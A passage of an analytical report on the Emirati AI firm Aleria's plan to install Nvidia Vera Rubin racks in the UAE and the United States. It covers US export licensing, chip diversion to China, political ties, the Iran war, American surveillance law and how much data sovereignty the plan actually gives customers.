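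3. **Several departments review it.** BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. They are supposed to decide or escalate a case within 90 days, but the clock stops while officials wait for more information.
4. **BIS sets conditions.** It can limit who uses the machines, require security measures and demand regular reports.
5. **The conditions continue after delivery.** Aleria could not simply resell the racks or move them to another country.

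Assembling the racks in Taiwan or Mexico would not avoid these restrictions, because the United States also claims control over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps this claim in force worldwide.

### What Washington has allowed so far

The May 2025 understanding between the two governments set a direction for policy but did not replace export licences. The yearly quota that Patel and colleagues reported is for G42 and American companies, so Aleria has no obvious share. There is no public sign that Aleria has arranged to use part of G42's share, although its 2,016 GPUs would take up only 2 per cent of it and both companies are within Sheikh Tahnoon's business circle.

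The approvals came months later and were much smaller than the quota. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licences in September to ship GB300s equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to the UAE. Later in November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish in detail.

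Aleria's racks are a substantial request compared with these approvals. Their computing power in H100-equivalents would be about a fifth of G42's entire authorisation. By TPP score, which is roughly 5,000 for an A100, they would equal about 56,500 A100s, nearly as many as Microsoft's September licences covered. BIS may count differently, but it is unlikely to treat 28 racks of its most tightly controlled chips as a routine sale.

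The White House also said in May 2025 that the UAE had committed to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Aleria's plan fits this condition, because the first American batch would have more computing power than the UAE racks and use nearly three times as much electricity. The commitment could explain why an Abu Dhabi company that sells local control is putting most of its chips in the United States, but this is a guess. Aleria has given customer demand as its reason and has not mentioned the commitment.

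### Does any licence cover Aleria?

No public licence does. There is no announcement from Aleria, Nvidia or the Commerce Department, and the known approvals are for other companies.

US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that Aleria has no licence. The approvals for Microsoft and G42 are public because the company or the government chose to announce them. Aleria could already have a licence, be waiting for one, or not have applied.

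Aleria's earlier purchase of GB300 systems slightly helps its case. Those systems also need a licence to enter the UAE, so if Aleria really is running them there, someone must have obtained permission or used an existing licence. A buyer with a good record on a first shipment has a better chance of approval for a second. But Aleria has never said how many GB300 systems it bought, and officials might approve one or two racks for a known customer more readily than 28 racks of a newer generation.

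Politics is another obstacle. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. Departments do not usually disclose that another part of government wrote their rules, so the disclosure suggests that officials above BIS are now taking a close interest in chip exports. That interest makes individual decisions harder to predict.

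The new rule could also slow the wider programme of ten planned sites that Aleria and DDN announced in March. Brazil, one of the countries they named, is among five that now need licences for the first time since the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. They also named Oman, which is in the same group as the UAE. Some American-owned buyers are exempt in the five new countries, so the need for a licence in Brazil may depend on whether DDN or Aleria owns the machines.

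### Why the American site avoids this step

Nvidia needs no export licence to deliver a chip to a data centre in Texas or Ohio, even if the buyer is foreign, because the chip does not leave the United States. Aleria could therefore install all 8,640 GPUs there without permission from BIS, and would need it only if it later moved them to Abu Dhabi.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can review foreign purchases of American businesses on security grounds, could also examine the deal if Aleria bought an existing data centre company. It usually has no power over a foreign company that builds a new site, except near military bases and other sensitive places.

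The lack of a licence probably also explains some of the plan's sequence. Aleria can use American capacity while it waits for permission to send machines to the UAE.

### The fear that chips or computing power will reach China

American officials restricted chip sales to the UAE before the 2025 agreement because of the country's close ties to China, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). The simplest worry is that a buyer could ship the chips onward. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said this was not difficult to prevent because an inspector could visit a data centre and count the racks.

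He has a point about machines of this kind, since it would be hard to remove one of 28 large, liquid-cooled racks unnoticed. Patel and colleagues also thought the concern about diversion was overplayed, partly because American companies would operate most of the UAE's chips. That reason does not apply to Aleria, which would operate its own racks or hand them to local customers. Patel and colleagues favoured inspections over software that reports a chip's location, because someone with physical access to the chip could fake the signal.

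Counting racks would not detect or stop a Chinese company that rented the machines over the internet and trained a model while every chip stayed in Abu Dhabi. Patel and colleagues proposed strict identity checks for large customers, but warned that shell companies can defeat them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, for example, had made most of the silicon for Huawei's AI chips to fill orders from another company.

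The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Companies with a parent in one of those places count too.

Each Vera Rubin GPU has a score of 140,000, so about 86 of them, slightly more than one rack, would reach the limit. For Blackwell Ultra, the limit is 200 GPUs. Aleria's 28 Vera Rubin racks have a combined score of 282 million, so it could rent out only about 4 per cent of them to Chinese customers before the extra licence requirement applied.

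According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies when the use changes after delivery. Aleria couldn't obtain the chips for an Emirati ministry and later rent them to a large Chinese customer without new permission. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so splitting the work among sites would not avoid the rule. Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't risk restrictions on future exports.

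There is no public evidence that Aleria has Chinese customers or has diverted chips. If it sells mainly to Emirati ministries and banks, as it says, the rule may help it, because it can give BIS a simple promise to keep Chinese companies off the machines. Aleria would find it harder to vouch for the "more than 1,000 customers" that DDN mentions.

Still, a cautious official has recent reasons to hesitate over licences. In November, Rainey (2026) reported in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* that restricted Nvidia processors had ended up in China. The report did not concern Aleria, but a scandal over one buyer can easily delay licences for others. Morrison Foerster also wrote that people expected intense scrutiny from Congress.

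### Sheikh Tahnoon and the Trump family

The other dispute is about business ties between Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed and the Trump family. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs IHC and controls G42, also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. MGX used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company the Trump family helped to found, to pay for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty announced the arrangement about two weeks before the May 2025 chip agreement. The New York Times examined the two deals that September and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

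In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million, in a deal signed four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Trump family entities were due to receive $187 million of the first payment. Critics, including the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, called this corruption and demanded that the administration reverse the chip approvals.

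Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. World Liberty said Trump had no part in the transaction and that it made the deal because the deal was best for the company. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

The payments create an obvious conflict of interest, whatever Trump knew, but they do not show that he approved chips because of them. The administration had other reasons to favour the sales, including keeping the Gulf away from Chinese suppliers, and it gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same allowance as G42.

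None of these reports names Aleria. Sheikh Tahnoon's access to the White House might help Aleria get its licence, but a sale to another company in his circle would also attract scrutiny from Democrats, who did well in the November midterm elections.

### When can Nvidia deliver Vera Rubin?

Even with a licence, Aleria would have to wait its turn for delivery. Nvidia said in January 2026 that the new generation was in full production, and in February that it had sent the first samples to customers. The company planned to start volume shipments in the second half of the year.

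In March, NVIDIA said the Vera processor, the rack's CPU, was in "full production" and expected partners to sell it from the second half of 2026. Complete racks may ship more slowly than the processor, because each one also needs other kinds of chip, dozens of trays and a liquid cooling system.

American cloud companies got the machines first. In January Nvidia named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the first companies that would offer them, along with four specialist cloud providers. One of the four, CoreWeave, ran the first Vera Rubin performance test that Nvidia publicised, and by July the racks were running at CoreWeave and three of the large companies. Nvidia also listed 11 cloud companies that plan to use the Vera processor, none of them from the Gulf.

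It makes commercial sense for Nvidia to supply the largest buyers first, because they can take thousands of racks, have buildings ready and help Nvidia fix early faults. Aleria wants 28 racks. It may not be last, though, because a small order can sometimes fit into a gap in the schedule, and Nvidia likes to have national projects to show other governments.

Aleria also needs a building in the UAE with 6 to 7 megawatts of IT power and enough cooling for the summer. The March release does not name one. Once Aleria has a building, installing and testing the racks would normally take weeks or months, depending on how much of the power and cooling is ready.

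G42 received its first large authorisation six months after the May 2025 understanding, which allows a rough estimate for Aleria. If someone applied for Aleria's licence soon after March 2026 and the review also took six months, approval could have come in autumn 2026. Delivery and installation might then take until the first half of 2027. If the application is still waiting under the new rule, they are more likely to finish in the second half of 2027 or later.

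### The war with Iran

Iran's attacks showed that data centres in the Gulf are physical targets. Amazon said in March 2026 that drones had struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut power to the computers, and water from fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

Aleria has not reported any damage to its own systems. The 28 racks had probably not arrived by then, so the war is more likely to have delayed them than destroyed them. Contractors may have had trouble bringing in equipment, and insurers often exclude war damage or charge heavily to cover it. Neither Aleria nor Nvidia has announced a delay for these reasons.

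In October, Ruth Berry of Nvidia said that the company's AI plans for the Middle East "have not changed" despite the conflict (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, The National). Her statement suggests that Nvidia has not withdrawn from the region, but Nvidia has reason to reassure customers with billions of dollars to spend. The statement also doesn't establish when the machines will be delivered, since the schedule could slip even if the plans stay the same.

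The war could also affect the supply of parts. Much of Nvidia's networking business is in Israel, including work on the InfiniBand and Ethernet equipment that Aleria plans to use. Nvidia told investors that the conflict had not significantly affected this supply chain, which includes about 5,900 employees in Israel, according to Inc. Arabia's *Record data center demand lifts Nvidia up*. Nvidia warned that a longer or wider war could significantly affect it. A shortage of networking equipment would delay the American site too.

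A protected building is much easier to find for Aleria's 28 racks than for Stargate UAE's thousands, and Aleria could put its racks in a basement or divide them between two sites. But local control makes it harder to recover from an attack. A ministry that must keep its records in the UAE cannot move its work to another country, as an ordinary cloud customer can. It needs a second set of machines in the UAE, and Aleria has not mentioned one.

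### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, the day after the new export rule took effect, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres in other countries. He also promised penalties and said that China would otherwise take the data centres, according to the Associated Press's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026).

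The threat does not apply to Aleria's American site. A foreign company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a data centre in the United States is the kind of investment Trump says he wants.

It is much less clear what Trump's threatened tax would mean for the UAE racks, because there is no written policy. Trump said he had not yet told his own officials about the idea. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* that Trump's only example was an unnamed company that wanted to build in Finland, and that none of the White House's releases that day set out a tax. Taken literally, the threat would not apply to Aleria, because Aleria is Emirati. Nvidia and DDN are American, but they would be selling equipment to Aleria, not building a data centre.

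Stargate UAE looks more exposed, since OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. But Trump helped announce the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025, and a heavy tax on it would undermine his own agreement. BIS had also said five days earlier that it wanted to promote American technology around the world. These contradictions make a broad tax on existing Gulf projects unlikely, but they also make the policy hard to plan around.

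Business publications in the region disagreed about the consequences. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) described an added risk to $153 billion of planned Gulf projects. Essaid's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) suggested that local technology companies could gain an edge from uncertainty about American policy and turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently stepped down.

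The optimistic case for Aleria is that American cloud companies build less in Abu Dhabi and leave more government work for local firms. That could help Aleria, but only if it can still get chips, and it needs an export licence for every rack it plans to install in the UAE. A president who believes that data centres abroad will fall into China's hands could restrict those licences far more easily than he could create a new tax.

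### Opposition to data centres in the United States

Local opposition is the more practical threat to the American site. Communities across the country have turned against large data centres, mostly over electricity prices, and the issue helped Democrats who promised tighter controls win seats in the midterms. The Associated Press expects tougher regulation even if Trump blocks it at the federal level. Trump has urged communities to bargain with developers instead of refusing them, and said that in one place each resident receives $10,000.

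On 19 November the Senate approved a bill that would speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. It would also make data centres pay for the energy they use and for upgrades to the grid. The House had not yet voted on it. The bill could help Aleria get power sooner but at a higher price.

If Aleria is renting space in a finished data centre, the first 8,640 GPUs should face little local resistance. The site is also small by current standards, at 25 megawatts. The expansion to 16,000 GPUs is more vulnerable to resistance because it needs more electricity than the announced site can supply at full load. Aleria would probably have to seek new capacity when many communities are becoming less willing to provide it.

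## How much control over its AI does the UAE gain?

The 28 racks planned for the UAE would give the country more control over where it keeps sensitive data and who runs the computers, but almost none over the supply of chips, which would still depend on Nvidia and American export policy. The larger American part of the plan adds no control over Emirati data, because US authorities can demand data from computers in the United States. It might also expose some of the data in Abu Dhabi.

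### Leandri's case

Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, argues that if local AI is clearly worse than what OpenAI, Microsoft or Google sells, ministries and companies will use the foreign service and hand over their information. He told The National that the UAE therefore needs the best GPUs to run the best models, and control of the software to decide how the data and machines behave. "Intelligence in the cloud … is the intelligence of somebody else," he said. He wants this local control only for the most sensitive 30 per cent of digital activity and would leave the rest on global platforms.

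A local system can protect confidential information only if officials use it, so it has to compete with services like ChatGPT on speed and accuracy. An official whose local system is slow and inaccurate will be tempted to paste a confidential letter into ChatGPT instead.

His claim about GPUs is weaker. An older chip can usually run the same model, only more slowly and with more electricity. Buying the best chips also doesn't provide access to the best models. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI does not let customers inspect or modify the systems behind its proprietary models. Aleria's customers can run only what Aleria builds or what other developers let them install.

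The 30 per cent is also hard to separate from the other 70. Leandri puts buying coffee in the 70 per cent and financial systems in the 30, but paying for coffee by card creates a bank record, and food delivery records can show where a soldier lives. An organisation would do better to ask, for each kind of record, what would happen if a foreign government read it or a foreign company cut off the service.

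### Nvidia's interest in the idea

Nvidia did more than any other company to spread the term "sovereign AI". In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". He made the same case at a government summit in Dubai in February 2024. Nvidia says that around that time the digital arm of Dubai's electricity and water utility agreed to build a data centre with it.

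Nvidia argues that local computers keep a country's data within its borders and let it build models that reflect its languages and culture. Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that this idea, known as sovereign AI, brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. Governments are especially useful customers because the big American cloud companies, which buy most of Nvidia's chips, are developing their own chips. By June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", its name for data centres built as complete AI systems, in at least 25 countries.

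The argument has some support, even though the seller benefits from it. Meinhardt and colleagues found that many of these projects keep public records in the country and give local developers their first real access to GPUs. But critics accuse the industry of "sovereignty washing", or selling independence while tying customers to American suppliers for the long term. A customer that moved from Nvidia to AMD or Intel would have to rewrite much of its code.

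Aleria's design relies on Nvidia's software and networks as well as its GPUs, so replacing the GPUs would also mean replacing or adapting a good part of the system around them.

### What counts as sovereign?

NVIDIA calls the Abu Dhabi government's Oracle-based system sovereign. Twenty-five government bodies use it, and more than 15,000 people log in each day. Deloitte, which helps run the project, says sensitive government data stays in the emirate. By this definition, sovereignty depends mainly on where the data is kept, though Leandri would also want control of the software.

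Researchers tend to treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law, with enough independence over data, computing power, model adaptation and safety controls. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) uses the more practical test of whether the operator can observe the system, make decisions about it, check those decisions and act on them within local rules.

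The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, says that no country can claim complete self-sufficiency in AI, and that countries which fail to adopt it may also lose sovereignty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier in AI. These are the best arguments for buying from Nvidia, since a ministry with good American hardware has more control over its work than one with no useful AI.

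The American think tank Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies where it depends on others, spreads its purchases among suppliers and insists on portable systems. The UAE is concentrating its purchases instead of spreading them. In *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, Essaid (2026) quotes the country's ambassador to Washington as saying of American technology, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it."

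Malaysia has chosen instead to host data centres run by both Amazon and China's Alibaba, so it has an alternative if either the United States or China cuts off access. But this means data stored in Malaysia can fall under both American and Chinese law, as Huynh (2026) points out in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*. The UAE reduces its exposure to Chinese law but has no ready replacement for Nvidia. Its promise to invest heavily in the United States gives it some bargaining power, but that power depends on good relations with Washington.

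### Control, question by question

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, divide control of computing power into three levels:

- how much of it is on a country's territory;
- the nationality of the companies that own the data centres;
- the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

A study of nine cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market found that a country can have strong control at one level, such as the location of data centres, and weak control at another, such as their ownership or the supply of chips. Aleria's racks in the UAE would be on Emirati soil and probably have an Emirati owner, but they would use American chips. The American site would have, at most, an Emirati owner.

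The owner of a data centre does not necessarily operate it, and American operators like those at Stargate UAE are common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States, using public information. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the total by investment value, so they tended to run the larger ones. These figures are rough because more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator.

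| Question | American site | UAE site |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the machines stand? | United States, exact place undisclosed | UAE, exact place undisclosed |
| Whose law applies? | American law, though the UAE has some authority over Aleria | Emirati law, with American conditions on the chips |
| Who owns them? | Probably Aleria | Aleria or its customers |
| Who operates them? | Probably Aleria | Aleria or its customers |
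| Who supplies the chips? | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Who maintains the software? | Aleria, Nvidia and DDN | Aleria, Nvidia and DDN |
| Who can stop supplies or updates? | Those three companies and the US government | The same, and the racks need a US export licence |

The UAE gains control in the second, third and fourth rows of the table. If Aleria or a ministry ran the 28 racks, there would be no American operator for the US government to give orders to, whereas Stargate UAE has one.

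A local system also protects against a sudden loss of service. In June 2026 an American export-control order forced the AI company Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide, as the consultancy Axon Partners Group recounts in *The Sovereignty Paradox*. The models returned on 1 July. A model installed on a server in Abu Dhabi would normally have kept running, which is the best practical argument for what Aleria sells.

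That protection weakens with time. GPUs fail, and programmers find security holes that only the supplier can properly fix. After a few years the owner will also want newer chips. Kazakhstan waited much longer than planned for its first supercomputer because of American controls on Nvidia chips, so even a friendly customer can't count on deliveries. With a large stock of spare parts and a copy of all the software, the UAE could keep its systems running for longer, but it would eventually need Nvidia or a competitor.

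### What American authorities could demand

A government normally has authority over what happens on its territory. Richardson and colleagues describe computing power inside the United States as clearly under American jurisdiction, and Emirati ownership does not change that.

In a criminal case, the U.S. Code lets authorities require a provider of "remote computing" to disclose the contents of customers' communications. They don't have to notify the customer first if they have a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. A remote computing provider stores or processes data for the public over a network, so Aleria would probably qualify if it served many customers from the American site. If it didn't qualify, prosecutors could still seek an ordinary search warrant or subpoena.

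The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled that a provider must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the data is held abroad (U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*). The act changed neither the process nor the standard of proof for obtaining data, according to the legal publication Lawfare. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Balsillie Papers, 2026) reports that Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025 confirmed that American providers cannot guarantee to keep foreign data out of reach of US legal process.

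Aleria's expansion into the United States could slightly weaken the UAE's control over data stored on racks there. A large American business would give US courts a stronger reason to treat Aleria as a provider under their authority. If its engineers could log in to a customer's rack in Abu Dhabi, a court might decide that Aleria controlled the data on it and order the company to hand the data over.

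Aleria could reduce the risk by giving the American business to a separate company with no access to Emirati systems. It could also let UAE customers run their racks without remote access. It has not publicly committed to either.

**Intelligence agencies** have separate powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 let them target foreigners abroad without a court order for each person, and required communications companies to help. An official in Abu Dhabi who sent questions to an AI model in the United States would have fitted that description. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of the companies that must help, and CyberScoop reported that critics said this could dramatically expand surveillance. The wider definition may well include a data centre operator such as Aleria.

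Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that agencies can therefore continue collecting until 17 March 2027, and that senior Democrats want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Opponents want a warrant requirement, but the proposal before Congress would do little for an Emirati official because it concerns searches for Americans' information.

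If Congress does not renew the law, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An Emirati ministry would meet that test almost by definition because it is part of a foreign government.

The president can also authorise some surveillance for up to a year without a court order, including the collection of technical intelligence from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls. A server rack that a ministry owned and ran alone in the United States might fit this description better than a shared service. Government ownership, which Aleria presents as the way to gain control, could therefore make surveillance in the United States easier.

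None of this shows that American agencies would read data belonging to Aleria's customers. The risk is close to zero for an Emirati shop's stock records, but a cautious ministry should assume that the agencies would be interested in defence plans or negotiations with Washington.

### What encryption and agreements could prevent

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. If an Emirati bank stored encrypted files in the American data centre and kept the key in Abu Dhabi, Aleria could give a court only scrambled text. Microsoft offers a version of this in its sovereign cloud, where customers hold the keys and can withdraw access.

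With the usual methods, a computer must decrypt a file before an AI model can read it. Anyone with enough access to the machine could then copy the file.

Confidential computing narrows this gap. The processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the data centre's staff cannot read, and the customer can check remotely that the right software is running there. The customer would then have to trust the chip's designer to make that protection work and Aleria not to put a leak in the software. Aleria has not said publicly whether it will offer confidential computing at the American site.

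Agreements between governments would help less. The CLOUD Act lets the United States sign agreements under which foreign police can request data directly from American companies instead of using slower diplomatic channels. A partner country must protect human rights, privacy and the rule of law, and it cannot use the agreement to target Americans, as Lawfare explains. Only Britain and Australia have agreements in force, and talks with the European Union and Canada have stalled.

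The UAE has no such agreement, and the campaign group Freedom House rates the country "not free", so it may struggle to meet the conditions for one. An agreement would mainly give Emirati police faster access to data in the United States. It might also give Aleria a better legal basis for objecting when an American order conflicted with Emirati law, but it would not stop intelligence surveillance.

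### Does the data stay in the customer's own jurisdiction?

In its March release, Aleria promised customers a complete service "running entirely within their own jurisdiction". Whether that is true depends on the customer and the site:

- **An Emirati ministry using the UAE racks.** The data would be in the country and under its law. American companies would still supply the chips, storage and some of the software, but they would not need to hold the data. Here the promise is mostly true.
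- **An Emirati ministry using the American site.** The promise would be false.
- **An American company using the American site.** The data would stay under American law, but governments can also claim authority over their own companies' conduct abroad. Abu Dhabi could put pressure on Aleria, much as Washington can on Microsoft. American agencies may find this a reason to buy elsewhere.
- **A customer in another country.** Leandri told Essaid that about 60 per cent of Aleria's customers are outside the UAE, and that its technology is in use in Kazakhstan, South Africa, Europe and Latin America as well as the United States. Neither of the two sites would keep a South African bank's data in South Africa. Aleria would have to install machines there.

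The promise can therefore describe a rack in the customer's own building. It can't describe the whole expansion.

### Could the sensitive work stay in the UAE?

Aleria could reasonably reply that the American GPUs can serve American customers or do less sensitive work, while the UAE racks hold the health, financial and government records. Most of its customers are abroad, so it has a commercial reason to want capacity outside the UAE. It could also train a model in the United States on public text and copy the finished model to Abu Dhabi, where customers could adapt it with their own data without sending patient records abroad.

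Emirati law would push some customers towards this division anyway. A 2019 federal law on health data generally bars organisations from storing or processing abroad the health information of patients treated in the UAE, though the health ministry can allow exceptions. So the hospital in the earlier example would usually have to use the UAE racks.

But Aleria has not said it will divide the work this way. In the release, DDN's regional director said that both sites would handle large-scale training and inference. Aleria described the American data centre as built for "secure, sovereign AI operations" and sized for "national workload requirements", but did not name the nation. CairoScene's August account did not mention a division either. Leandri's 70/30 split is not between the two sites, because he would leave the less sensitive 70 per cent on global platforms such as Google's.

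The division is most likely to break down through backup copies. In May 2026 Leandri told Essaid that Aleria had first considered a single centre but now had to spread its system over several, especially for security. DDN's Paul Bloch said the sites would back each other up, so customers would not lose their data if one went down. If all the sites were in the UAE, this would protect a ministry's records against an attack and keep them under Emirati law, but a backup in the United States would put a second copy of everything under American law.

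After the Iranian strikes, keeping a backup in the United States would be tempting and perhaps sensible. A customer should decide whether to do so before signing, and the contract should specify the location of backups, activity logs and support staff as well as the main database.

### Control by the state, the company or the public

A ministry gains the most control if it owns its rack, holds the encryption keys and can dismiss Aleria without losing the system. If it rents a service instead, Aleria, which developed inside IHC, makes the daily decisions. The state would probably still have great influence over Aleria through Sheikh Tahnoon, but that influence would depend on one powerful official rather than on a contract that any ministry could enforce.

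Leandri has promised that customers' data stays "entirely yours" and that Aleria does not need it to train its models, CXO Insight Middle East reported in October 2025. This is welcome, because some AI companies train on what their users upload. The promise does not settle who else could gain access to the data, or whether the people described in the records have any say.

The UAE's general data protection law, Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021, gives those people some protection. They can see and correct the data that companies hold about them, ask for its deletion in some cases, and object to certain decisions made entirely by software. Organisations must keep the data secure and usually need consent or another legal reason to use it.

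However, the law as enacted exempts government data, public bodies that process personal data, and data held by the security and judicial authorities. It also exempts health and banking data covered by other laws, and companies in free zones with their own data laws. Much of Leandri's sensitive 30 per cent is therefore outside it. Hospitals and banks have separate confidentiality rules, but a resident would have much weaker grounds for objecting if a ministry used Aleria's software to combine tax, travel and welfare records.

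Keeping the records in Abu Dhabi protects residents from a foreign government or company. It also makes the records easy for the UAE's security services to access, on a system from a company whose chief executive used to sell surveillance. A patient who mainly fears that an American company will exploit her medical history is better off with storage in the UAE, but a journalist or dissident who fears the Emirati authorities might be safer with a server abroad.
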